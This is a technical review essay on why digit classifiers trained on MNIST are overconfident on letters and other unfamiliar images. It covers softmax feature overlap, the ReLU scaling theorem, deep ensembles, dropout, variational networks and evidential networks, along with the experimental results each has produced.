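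A person can tell a B from an 8 by its straight left side, but a digit classifier doesn't have to learn that difference because its training never requires it to separate the two. In the extreme case, a letter and a digit produce identical features, so any score calculated from those features is the same for both. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) calls this feature overlap. In one of its examples, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently classified MNIST digits as ankle boots with high confidence.

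Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested a LeNet that misread only 0.51% of the MNIST test digits on handwritten letters from EMNIST. Its mean confidence was 99.1% on digits and 82.1% on letters, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 88.3%. A threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 37.4% of the letters.

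Some of that confidence is reasonable. Hein and colleagues point out that a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. They therefore looked more closely at the letters a to d, which usually look different from digits, and found that the examples with the highest confidence did resemble digits. But visible resemblance cannot explain every case, because the same network also reached 99.6% confidence on a greyscale photograph that looked nothing like a digit.

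Hein and colleagues also tested whether networks are overconfident partly because they never train on unfamiliar images. They added noise images to the training data and changed the loss to reward spreading probability evenly across the ten digits on those images. Mean confidence on greyscale photographs fell from 49% to about 11%, although the network had never trained on photographs. The error rate on digits rose only slightly, to 0.74%. An accurate digit classifier can therefore have low confidence on photographs, but ordinary training does not require it. On EMNIST letters, the same change reduced mean confidence only from 82% to 79%. Hein and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the similarity between letters and digits.

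### What happens when an input grows without limit

The theorem by Hein and colleagues concerns a more extreme kind of unfamiliar input. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any image, some of these units are active and the rest output zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network only multiplies pixel values by fixed numbers and adds constants. Each logit is then a simple linear function of the image $x$:

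$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Here $v_k$ contains one fixed number per pixel, and $a_k$ is a constant. A network has a finite number of units, so there are finitely many patterns of active units. These patterns divide the input space into regions, each with its own $v_k$ and $a_k$. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.

Now multiply every pixel of an image by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow. The inputs $\alpha x$ lie on a straight line that starts at zero. This line cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so it must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, the logits are

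$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

Each logit now changes at a constant rate, $v_k \cdot x$. Let $m$ be the digit with the highest rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_m}$ gives its probability:

$$p_m(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{-\alpha (v_m - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_m}}$$

Since $m$ has the highest rate, $(v_m - v_k)\cdot x$ is positive for every other digit, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows and the probability of $m$ approaches one. If the constants are equal and the gap between the logit for $m$ and each of the other nine grows by 2 per unit of $\alpha$, confidence is 0.45 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.86 at 2, 0.98 at 3 and 0.9996 at 5.

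The argument fails if two digits tie for the highest rate. This can happen for a few exceptional inputs, or if two digits have exactly the same $v_k$ in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The result covers convolutional networks as well as fully connected ones. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the problem, because dividing the logits by $T$ only makes the gaps between them grow more slowly.

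In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of terms that depend on the distance between the input and the training examples. These terms all shrink to zero far from the training data, so the logits become equal and each digit's probability approaches 0.1. High confidence far from the training data therefore depends on the network's design, not on softmax alone.

The 2016 network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that the output of a GELU network diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens towards zero in the other.

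### Letters are not far away in this sense

Scaled pixel values lie between 0 and 1 for both notMNIST letters and MNIST digits, so the letter test never reaches the limit of ever larger $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues say that, because of this bound, their theorem does not directly apply to images.

The results on real images are also better explained by features that letters share with digits than by distance alone. The LeNet's mean confidence was 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 49% on greyscale photographs. If confidence grew as images became less like digits, this order should be reversed.

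The theorem still has some relevance to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for the MNIST network, compared with 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then clipped every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, and the MNIST network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of these images. A network can therefore be highly confident on meaningless input within the valid pixel range. But the researchers chose the factors to produce high confidence, so this percentage doesn't measure how often it occurs on images that weren't selected this way, such as letters.

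The theorem matters more directly for inputs without a natural limit, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers a network that predicts a patient's future condition from a brain scan and how far ahead to predict. In the experiments, predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed data, well within the period a doctor might ask about.

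### Why confidence still separates many images

Softmax confidence can help detect unfamiliar images, which is surprising if networks have no reason to be unsure about them. Pearce and colleagues collected earlier tests in which softmax confidence achieved AUROCs from about 75% to 99%. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. Pearce and colleagues attribute the success of softmax confidence to two side effects of ordinary training.

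In the last layer, each class has a vector of weights, and an image gets a high logit for a class when its features point in the same direction as that vector. As a side effect of training, these vectors tend to have similar lengths and spread out evenly. Images of each digit form a tight group around that digit's vector, which leaves a large low-confidence area between the groups where unfamiliar images can fall.

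To test whether this arrangement mattered, Pearce and colleagues trained LeNet on three MNIST digits and used Fashion-MNIST's clothing images as the probe set. In some versions the last layer's weights were free to train. In others the researchers fixed them, in either the evenly spread arrangement or a less favourable one, and trained the rest of the network around them. Accuracy on digits stayed around 99.5% in every version, but AUROC for detecting clothing was high only when the weights were free to train or fixed in the evenly spread arrangement.

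The other side effect is that a deep network acts as a filter. It learns to respond to the features that distinguish digits, so an image without those features usually produces weaker activity in the last layer. If some of the features are present, they often occur in combinations that no digit produces. Pearce and colleagues summarise both effects in a simplified formula. With ten classes and the common length of the weight vectors set to one, confidence is

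$$\frac{1}{1 + 9\,e^{-r\left(\frac{1}{9} + c\right)}}$$

where $r$ is the overall strength of the features and $c$ measures how closely their combination matches the nearest digit, with 1 for a perfect match. A digit with $r = 8$ and $c = 0.95$ has a confidence of 0.998. A letter with equally strong features but a poorer match, $c = 0.6$, has a confidence of 0.97. It would rank below the digit, yet 0.97 would look trustworthy on its own. If the letter's features were half as strong, its confidence would fall to 0.66. The numbers are invented, but they show how a network can rank most letters below digits and still be very confident about them.

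Pearce and colleagues also looked for high-confidence images across the whole input space. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on them. Then they generated more than 100 million random patterns and picked out those with the highest confidence for each digit. The patterns were noisy, but all contained traces of digit shapes. This supports the idea of a filter, although the sample covered only a tiny fraction of the $2^{81}$ possible patterns. But when Hein and colleagues deliberately altered smoothed noise images to raise LeNet's confidence, its mean confidence reached 100%, even though the resulting images did not visibly resemble digits.

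Deeper networks seem to be better at filtering out unfamiliar inputs. In another test with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, extra convolutional layers soon stopped improving accuracy but continued to improve AUROC. Limited depth may be one reason a small fully connected network did poorly on notMNIST in 2016, though nobody has isolated depth as the cause.

Pearce and colleagues object to using the scaling theorem as a general argument against softmax. Diagrams of the problem usually show two-dimensional inputs, where the most obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to make a familiar one larger. Images can be unfamiliar in many other ways. Scaling up an image of a 7 makes it brighter, but it is still a 7, so it isn't clear that a detector should reject it.

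They then tried to measure why confidence sometimes fails. They trained an 18-layer network on each of five image sets and used the other four as probe sets. For each network, they compared a score based on softmax with one based on how common an image's features were among the training images. If the second score detected an image that the first missed, the features contained the necessary information but softmax had failed to use it. They attributed the remaining errors to feature overlap.

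Across the five sets, feature overlap reduced AUROC by an average of 7.4 points and softmax's failure to use available information reduced it by 4.2, so they concluded that overlap was the more important cause. The MNIST network showed the opposite. Its AUROC was 96.3% with softmax and 99.5% with the feature-based score, so softmax accounted for 3.2 points of the loss and overlap for only 0.5. Its probe sets were clothing, house numbers and colour photographs. Letters share more strokes with digits, so overlap would probably be larger for them, but the experiment did not include any.

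The 3.2 points also include losses caused by ambiguous digits. A network should have low confidence on a digit that could be either a 4 or a 9, so if there are many such digits, unfamiliar images are harder to separate from them by confidence. Pearce and colleagues cite an experiment in which critics of softmax added artificial ambiguous digits to MNIST. Confidence then detected Fashion-MNIST with an AUROC of 84%, compared with around 94% in Pearce and colleagues' own tests with ordinary MNIST. They accept this weakness and limit their defence of softmax to datasets with few ambiguous images and to unrelated probe sets. Letters fit the second condition less well than photographs do.

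### Preventing high confidence far from the data

Later researchers have found ways to stop confidence from approaching one as inputs grow. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network separately for each input, bounds the logits. Batch normalisation does not guarantee this, because it uses values stored from the training data. Other methods estimate how common an input's features are. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to changes, restates a proof that, under certain conditions on the network, this estimate approaches zero as almost any input grows.

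Rashid and colleagues' method, PreLoad, adds an eleventh class for unfamiliar input. The ten digit logits are weighted sums of the last layer's features. The eleventh logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with positive weights, so it grows faster when the features become very large. With a single feature $h$, a digit's logit might be $5h$ and the extra logit $0.1h^2$. At $h = 10$ the digit leads by 50 to 10, but at $h = 100$ the extra class leads by 1,000 to 500. They prove that no digit's probability can approach one as the input grows. They also train the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images to recognise unfamiliar images within the normal pixel range.

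The experiment compared PreLoad with a standard network and with a network that had an ordinary logit for its "none" class and trained on the same unrelated images as PreLoad. All three used the LeNet architecture and were trained on MNIST. The inputs for the far-away test were random noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Network | AUROC on EMNIST letters | AUROC on far-away noise |
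|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.2% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary "none" class | 96.4% | 16.4% |
| PreLoad | 89.0% | 100% |

The standard network separated most letters from digits but gave almost all the far-away noise higher confidence than the digits. PreLoad detected all the noise but was slightly worse than the standard network on letters. The ordinary "none" class was the best of the three on letters but failed on the noise. High confidence on letters and high confidence far from the data are therefore largely separate problems, and a method guaranteed to prevent one may not prevent the other.

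## Does averaging over many networks help?

Averaging the predictions of several networks often lowers confidence on letters more than on digits, but the size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. Training pushes all the networks towards the correct label for each digit, but not towards a shared answer for letters, so networks that started from different random weights may classify the same letter as different digits.

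Suppose five networks process a letter, each with a confidence of 0.95. Three answer 4 and two answer 9, and each gives the remaining 0.05 to the other of these two digits. The average probability of a 4 is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.05}{5} = 0.59$$

and the average probability of a 9 is 0.41. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the answer of any one of these networks but reject their average. If all five answered 4 with a confidence of 0.95, the average would also be 0.95, so averaging changes nothing when the networks make the same mistake. They may well do so, because they all learned from the same digits and can respond to the same strokes in a letter.

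Averaging also lowers confidence on digits that the networks disagree about, so it improves AUROC only if it lowers confidence more on letters than on digits. Five networks that are each almost certain can predict at most five different digits, so the entropy of their average can't be much higher than ln 5, or 1.61, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. The theorem by Hein and colleagues shows that a ReLU network becomes almost certain as inputs grow ever larger. An ensemble's confidence on such inputs therefore approaches the share of networks that predict the most common digit, which is 0.6 if three out of five agree.

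### Disagreement and ambiguity

An average of 0.59 for 4 and 0.41 for 9 can also come from five networks that each give exactly those probabilities. That would be a sensible response to a badly written digit that could be either. The averaged probabilities are the same in both cases, so neither confidence nor entropy can tell them apart. The difference appears when a researcher subtracts the average entropy of the single networks from the entropy of the averaged prediction:

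$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ contains the ten probabilities from network $m$, $\bar{p}$ is their average over all $M$ networks, and $D$ is the part of the total entropy that comes from disagreement.

| Predictions of the five networks | Total entropy | Average entropy of one network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answer 4 and two answer 9, all at 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
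| All give 0.59 to 4 and 0.41 to 9 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| All answer 4 at 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

$D$ is called mutual information because it measures how much we would learn about which network to trust if we knew the correct label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead add up how far each network's probabilities are from the average, which gives $M$ times $D$, or 2.39 in the first row.

Researchers often call the average entropy of the individual networks *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the data, and the disagreement between them *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning ignorance about the right model. In their survey of these methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that this division is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. For example, five networks trained on blurred images might all give high-entropy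 predictions for a digit that would be clear in a sharper image. That entropy would count as aleatoric, although it comes from the choice of input.

Disagreement also differs somewhat from unfamiliarity, and *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* objects that the measure used by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixes the two. Networks may disagree about a 7 with an unusual crossbar because the training set has few such 7s, and about an F because it is not a digit. The score is high in both cases, although more training digits would settle only the first disagreement.

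### Where the networks come from

Three methods dominate the tests on letters: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational Bayesian networks. Däubener and Fischer (2020), in *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*, point out that all three average predictions in the same way:

$$\bar{p}(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(k \mid x, w_s)$$

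Each $w_s$ is one complete set of network weights, and $S$ is the number of sets. The methods differ in how they produce these sets.

A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks with the same design. Each starts from different random weights and goes through the training images in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks and train each one on the whole training set. They also tried bagging, which trains each network on a random resample containing about 63% of the distinct examples, but bagging made their results worse. Five networks need five times the training, storage and computation of one, although they can train in parallel.

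Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on and run each image through the network many times. Each pass switches off a different random set of units, so the predictions vary and the researcher can average them. The method requires training and storing only one network, but 50 passes take about 50 times the computation of one.

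A Bayesian neural network replaces fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights. It starts with a *prior*, which states how plausible different weights are before training. The training data turn the prior into a *posterior*, which favours weights that fit the digits well. The ideal prediction would average over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability, but nobody can calculate that for a network of ordinary size. Variational inference therefore uses a simpler distribution, $q$, which often gives every weight its own mean and standard deviation. A weight might have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so that one sampled network uses 0.33 and another 0.26. Training adjusts $q$ to maximise

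$$\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, \text{prior}\right)$$

The sum rewards sampled networks for giving a high probability to the correct digit $y_n$ for each training image $x_n$. The KL term measures how far $q$ is from the prior and keeps the standard deviations from shrinking to almost zero. Its coefficient $\lambda$ is 1 in the exact version of the method, but researchers often reduce it because this improves accuracy. A variational network stores two numbers per weight instead of one, and every sampled network requires another pass.

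### How different the networks need to be

Dropout and the usual forms of variational inference sample networks close to a single solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different ones. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) describes this variety as a leading explanation for the success of deep ensembles.

Zamyatin and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble, a compact substitute for a deep ensemble. Its members share one large set of weights, and each has only a few numbers of its own that rescale the rows and columns. A layer that connects 200 units to 200 others has 40,000 weights, so four separate copies would need 160,000, while BatchEnsemble needs 41,600. The researchers trained four members on MNIST, using a small fully connected network, and counted how often pairs gave different answers. The BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed,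 whether the images were ordinary digits, altered digits or unfamiliar images, and their weights were nearly identical. Four separately trained networks disagreed substantially. BatchEnsemble's developers had reported stronger results, which Zamyatin and colleagues attribute largely to the bigger networks and longer training in that work.

A second experiment by the same researchers shows that some disagreement among the averaged networks is not necessarily enough to improve detection. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Dropout raised the average entropy on the house numbers from 0.48 for a single network to 0.61, but it also raised entropy on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.07 to 0.12. Its AUROC was 88.4%, no better than the single network's 89.3%. The deep ensemble reached an average entropy of 0.83 on the house numbers and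 an AUROC of 92.4%.

### The ensemble experiment of 2016

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with dropout on notMNIST. Their networks had three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each, with batch normalisation. The dropout version switched off 10% of the units after each layer. They varied the ensemble size and used the same number of dropout passes each time.

Ensembles and dropout both had low entropy on digits, as expected. On letters, entropy rose much faster as networks were added to the ensemble than as dropout passes were added. The dropout histogram still had a peak near zero, so the passes must have given almost the same prediction for some letters. More passes could not remove that peak, because averaging has no effect on predictions that are already the same.

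Some of the ensembles also used adversarial training, which adds a slightly altered copy of each training image. Each copy keeps the original label but has every pixel shifted by 1% of its range, in whichever direction increases the loss. Training on these copies makes predictions change more smoothly around the training digits. Entropy on letters rose slightly faster with adversarial training than without it.

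On a mixture of digits and letters, dropout's accuracy was low even at high confidence thresholds, because it assigned many letters enough confidence to pass. The ensembles did much better. Their predictions on digits had low entropy, so they probably weren't rejecting digits and letters alike. The paper presents its letter results as histograms and curves but gives no AUROC, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with later work.

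### Less encouraging results in 2019

Lakshminarayanan later joined Ovadia, Nado and colleagues in a larger comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained LeNet on MNIST and tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and variational inference. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that sample only the last layer. The sampling methods averaged 300 predictions per image, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

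Most of the methods had very low entropy and high confidence on notMNIST. Variational inference did best, with clearly higher entropy on letters, but it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits.

The same study covers covariate shift, using digits rotated or moved sideways. These digits still have correct labels, so the researchers could calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the ten predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others). Suppose a network mistakes a rotated 7 for a 1. If it gives 0.99 to the 1 and 0.01 to the 7, its Brier score is 0.196. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the score is 0.072. Lower is better, so the confident mistake scores worse. As the digits moved further from their normal position, accuracy fell by similar amounts for every method, but their Brier scores diverged. Variational inference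 had the best score by a wide margin once the shift was large.

Temperature scaling did poorly on shifted digits, where almost every other method except the ordinary network had a better Brier score. The researchers chose the temperature on held-out digits so that confidence would match accuracy, and it did on ordinary test digits. But the same temperature applies to every image, and a value that suits upright digits, which the network almost always reads correctly, is too low for rotated digits, which it often gets wrong. Letters aren't used to choose the temperature either, so good calibration on ordinary digits doesn't guarantee sensible confidence on other images.

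### What may explain the difference

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. On letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles only with dropout, so they did not test whether a variational network would do better. They also showed that entropy rises as an ensemble grows, but it can rise a lot and still be low for many letters.

The type of network is probably not the main reason for the remaining difference. Ovadia and colleagues saw similar trends with LeNet and with a fully connected network that had two hidden layers of 200 units, which is fairly close to the 2016 design. The number of dropout passes is also an unlikely cause, since passes beyond about five added little benefit in their tests on photographs.

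Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used batch normalisation and, for some ensembles, adversarial training. Ovadia and colleagues mention neither in describing their digit networks. They also tuned the batch size, learning rate and dropout rate to maximise the probability given to the correct labels of 10,000 held-out digits. Such tuning could produce networks that fit digits closely but are also very confident about letters. Neither group tested these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

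Variational inference's success on letters may also partly reflect lower confidence on everything, since it had the lowest confidence overall on the shifted digits. Ovadia and colleagues give no AUROC for notMNIST that could rule this out. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* offers some evidence that the benefit is real. Compared with a deep ensemble, two of its variational networks had only slightly lower mean confidence on digits (0.94 and 0.96, versus 0.97) but much lower mean confidence on letters (about 0.50, versus 0.74).

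### Other published figures

Several other papers report results on notMNIST. Däubener and Fischer repeated their experiment with ten random starts. *Sampling-based Bayesian Inference with gradient uncertainty* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared dropout with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to the training steps and keeps some of the weights it passes through as its sample. The table lists these papers' results for established methods and omits the new methods they propose.

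| Source | Network | Results on notMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* | Fully connected, one hidden layer of 100 units | AUROC: three variational methods 97.7%, 96.4% and 84.8%; dropout 92.8%; deep ensemble 86.2% |
| Däubener and Fischer | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 128 units | AUROC: variational 93.2% using entropy, 95.5% using the variance between sampled networks |
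| Park and colleagues | Convolutional, five layers | Mean entropy: dropout 0.67, SGLD 0.11 |

These figures can't be combined into a ranking. Park and colleagues report only the mean entropy on letters, with no AUROC and no entropy on digits for comparison. The choice of score also matters, since Däubener and Fischer's variational network gains more than two points when scored by variance instead of entropy. The images also vary. Däubener and Fischer used the first 10,000 letters of the version with 18,724 images, while Park and colleagues describe both the cleaned and uncleaned parts of notMNIST without specifying which they averaged over.

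Results vary widely even among variational methods. The three in the first row span 13 percentage points on the same network, and the weakest scores below the deep ensemble. The variational method that scored 96.4% uses the same kind of weight distribution as Däubener and Fischer's network, which reached 93.2% with entropy on a different architecture.

Dropout beats the ensemble in the first row, the reverse of what Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found. Ordinary ensembles also did poorly in *HyperGAN* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2019), where they were too confident on notMNIST. Ratzlaff and Li, who averaged 100 small convolutional networks for most methods, attributed this to overfitting and a lack of variety among the networks. Their evidence is entropy curves, with no AUROC. All four of these papers propose a new method and compare it with established ones, and researchers usually have more reason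 to tune their own method than its competitors.

A network that is less accurate on digits is not necessarily less confident on letters. Park and colleagues' SGLD network classified 95.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for dropout, but its predictions on letters had much lower entropy. Lower accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the low confidence of Ovadia and colleagues' variational network on letters.

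Däubener and Fischer found that changing how the training loss is averaged can improve detection of notMNIST letters, depending on the score used. Variational inference takes the logarithm of each sampled network's probability for the correct digit and then averages the logarithms. They reversed the order, averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose four sampled networks give the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and a fifth gives it 0.01. The standard loss is 0.93, mostly because of the fifth network, while the reversed order gives 0.23. The standard method therefore penalizes disagreement among the sampled networks more heavily. With the same architecture and prior, the reversed order raised the entropy-based AUROC on notMNIST from 93.2% to 97.6%. With variance as the score, the two methods performed about equally, at 95.3% and 95.5%.

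### Recent tests with few training digits

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared an ordinary LeNet-5 with a variational version. They trained both on at most 5,000 digits instead of the usual 60,000, because many real applications have little data. For each prediction, they averaged 500 sampled networks. The table shows how well entropy separated 5,000 test digits from 5,000 notMNIST letters.

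| Training digits | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, variational | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 54.2% | 85.7% |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 66.2% | 90.6% |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 82.5% | 93.2% |

With 500 digits, the ordinary network was hardly better than chance at detecting letters. Part of the gap in that row probably reflects its lower accuracy on the digits themselves, because a network that misclassifies one digit in six will be unsure about many of them. The last row is a fairer comparison because accuracy differed by less than one point. AUROC still differed by almost eleven points, which is better evidence for variational inference than the 2019 histograms, which show only entropy and confidence. Raina and Schmah didn't test an ensemble, so their results don't show whether variational networks or deep ensembles are better on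 letters.

Many errors remain despite the improvement. When catching 95% of the letters, the ordinary network trained on 5,000 digits also rejected 61% of the digits. The variational network rejected 26%, which would be far too many for most practical systems.

Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, detected letters no better than total entropy. With 5,000 training digits, its AUROC was 92.9%, compared with 93.2% for total entropy, and it also scored lower with fewer digits. It did far worse than total entropy in tests on photographs, which used a different network and a simpler prior. The researchers suspect the prior was the cause, but the experiment changed several things at once.

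### Limits of disagreement as a warning

Sampled networks are not guaranteed to disagree about unfamiliar images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that even exact Bayesian averaging need not be robust when the data change. The posterior describes which weights are plausible given the digits, the prior and the design of the network. If most of the plausible weights classify a D as a 0, the averaged prediction will be a confident 0.

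*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* summarises two earlier results that make this worry more concrete. Foong and colleagues found in 2019 that the common form of variational inference, which treats weights as independent, gives poor uncertainty estimates between well-separated groups of training data. Letters that combine features of several digits could fall into these gaps. Henning and colleagues found in 2021 that even networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior much more faithfully, did not detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, so a better approximation alone may not solve the problem.

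Artificial data allow a more controlled test, because the researcher knows where the training examples lie and where evidence is missing. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used such data to compare six methods on two-class problems. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data. But none of the deep learning methods, which included an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, consistently reflected the lack of evidence for out-of-distribution points in their uncertainty. The test did not involve images, so it is weak evidence of how often the methods fail on letters, but it shows that the failures are not limited to notMNIST.

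Deep ensembles perform better across a wider range of data than their notMNIST results suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the gold standard for uncertainty, and Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles did best on most of the other datasets they tested. Their main drawback is the computation needed to train and run several full networks.

Some of the same benefit may be available without averaging. Raina and Schmah also gave their ordinary network a different score, based on the distance between an image's ten logits and those of its fifth-nearest training digit. With 5,000 training digits, this raised its AUROC on notMNIST from 82.5% to 91.9%, close to the variational network's 93.2% from 500 sampled networks. With 500 training digits, the ordinary network reached 90.4%, compared with 85.7% for the variational network. A single network's logits therefore contained much of the information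 needed to detect the letters, but this information was lost in the softmax.

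## Can a single network be built to recognise unfamiliar input?

A single network can recognise many letters as unfamiliar if it estimates how much evidence supports its prediction, trains on examples of unfamiliar images, or compares an image's features with those of the training digits. These methods need much less computation to run than an ensemble, but they depend on assumptions that a developer can't confirm with digits alone.

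### Evidence instead of probabilities

Softmax discards the total amount of evidence, so Sensoy and colleagues replaced it with an output layer that preserves it. Their *evidential network* produces ten numbers, $e_0$ to $e_9$, none of which can be negative. Each number is the evidence for one digit. The network's probabilities and its uncertainty $u$ follow from simple arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=0}^{9} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{10}{S}$$

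The 10 in the last formula is the number of classes. If the network outputs evidence of 90 for the digit 7 and 0 for the others, $\alpha_7$ is 91, the other nine alphas are 1, and $S$ is 100. The 7 then has a probability of 0.91, and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence for any digit, $S$ is 10 and the uncertainty is 1.

| Evidence | Largest probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 90 for one digit | 0.91 | 0.10 |
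| 45 for each of two digits | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 10 for each of the ten digits | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The second row could describe a badly written digit that might be a 4 or a 9. The confidence is low, but the uncertainty is also low because the network produced plenty of evidence. The last two rows have identical probabilities and can be told apart only by $u$.

The formulas come from subjective logic, which *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes as an extension of probabilistic logic that can express "I don't know". In the first row, the network assigns a belief of 0.90 to the 7 and leaves 0.10 unassigned. Dividing the unassigned part equally among the ten digits adds 0.01 to each, so the 7 gets a probability of 0.91.

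The ten alphas also define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over all possible lists of ten probabilities. Its density at a list $p$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{k=0}^{9} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

When every alpha is 1, all lists of class probabilities are equally likely. As $S$, the sum of the alphas, grows, the distribution concentrates around its mean. An ensemble of five networks produces five such lists for an image, while an evidential network outputs a distribution over such lists in one pass.

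### Training and the letter experiment

For each training digit, Sensoy and colleagues minimise the squared error of the probabilities plus the variance of the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left[(y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Evidence of 90 for the correct digit gives a loss of about 0.01, no evidence gives 0.98, and evidence of 90 for a wrong digit gives 1.81. The network therefore has a lower loss with no evidence than with strong evidence for a wrong digit.

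This loss can still leave misleading evidence in place. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circular stroke, which the network may learn to treat as evidence for a 0, although a 6 can contain the same stroke. If few training images show this conflict, the network may keep producing evidence for a 0 when shown a 6, as long as its evidence for a 6 is stronger. They therefore add a penalty on evidence for wrong digits, which pulls those alphas towards 1. The penalty starts small and reaches full weight after ten passes through the data, because a strong early penalty could leave the network with no evidence for digits it might later learn to classify.

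A LeNet trained this way on MNIST classified 99.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary LeNet, even though predictions without any evidence counted as errors. On the notMNIST letters, the entropy of its predictions was much closer to the maximum of 2.30 than with dropout, a deep ensemble or several variational networks.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper shows the result only as cumulative entropy curves, with no AUROC and no matching curves for digits. The formulas also tend to raise entropy. An evidential network needs evidence of 890 for one digit to reach a confidence of 0.99, and with evidence of 90 its entropy is still 0.50. Its entropy could therefore be higher on digits as well as on letters. The experiment also doesn't show how well $u$ itself detects letters, because the researchers used entropy to compare all the methods fairly.

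The same network also responded more sensibly than softmax to the rotated 1 from the earlier experiment. Its uncertainty rose sharply once the digit was rotated past about 50 degrees. But neither the loss nor the penalty involves letters or any other unfamiliar images. If a D contains strokes that usually count as evidence for a 0, nothing in the training prevents the network from treating them as evidence for a 0.

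### The training objective sets the uncertainty

The main criticism of evidential networks is that their uncertainty reflects the training objective more than missing knowledge. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that training labels identify the correct class but don't indicate how uncertain a network should be. A loss can reward correct probabilities because labels provide evidence about them, but labels provide no similar evidence about the proper spread of a Dirichlet distribution.

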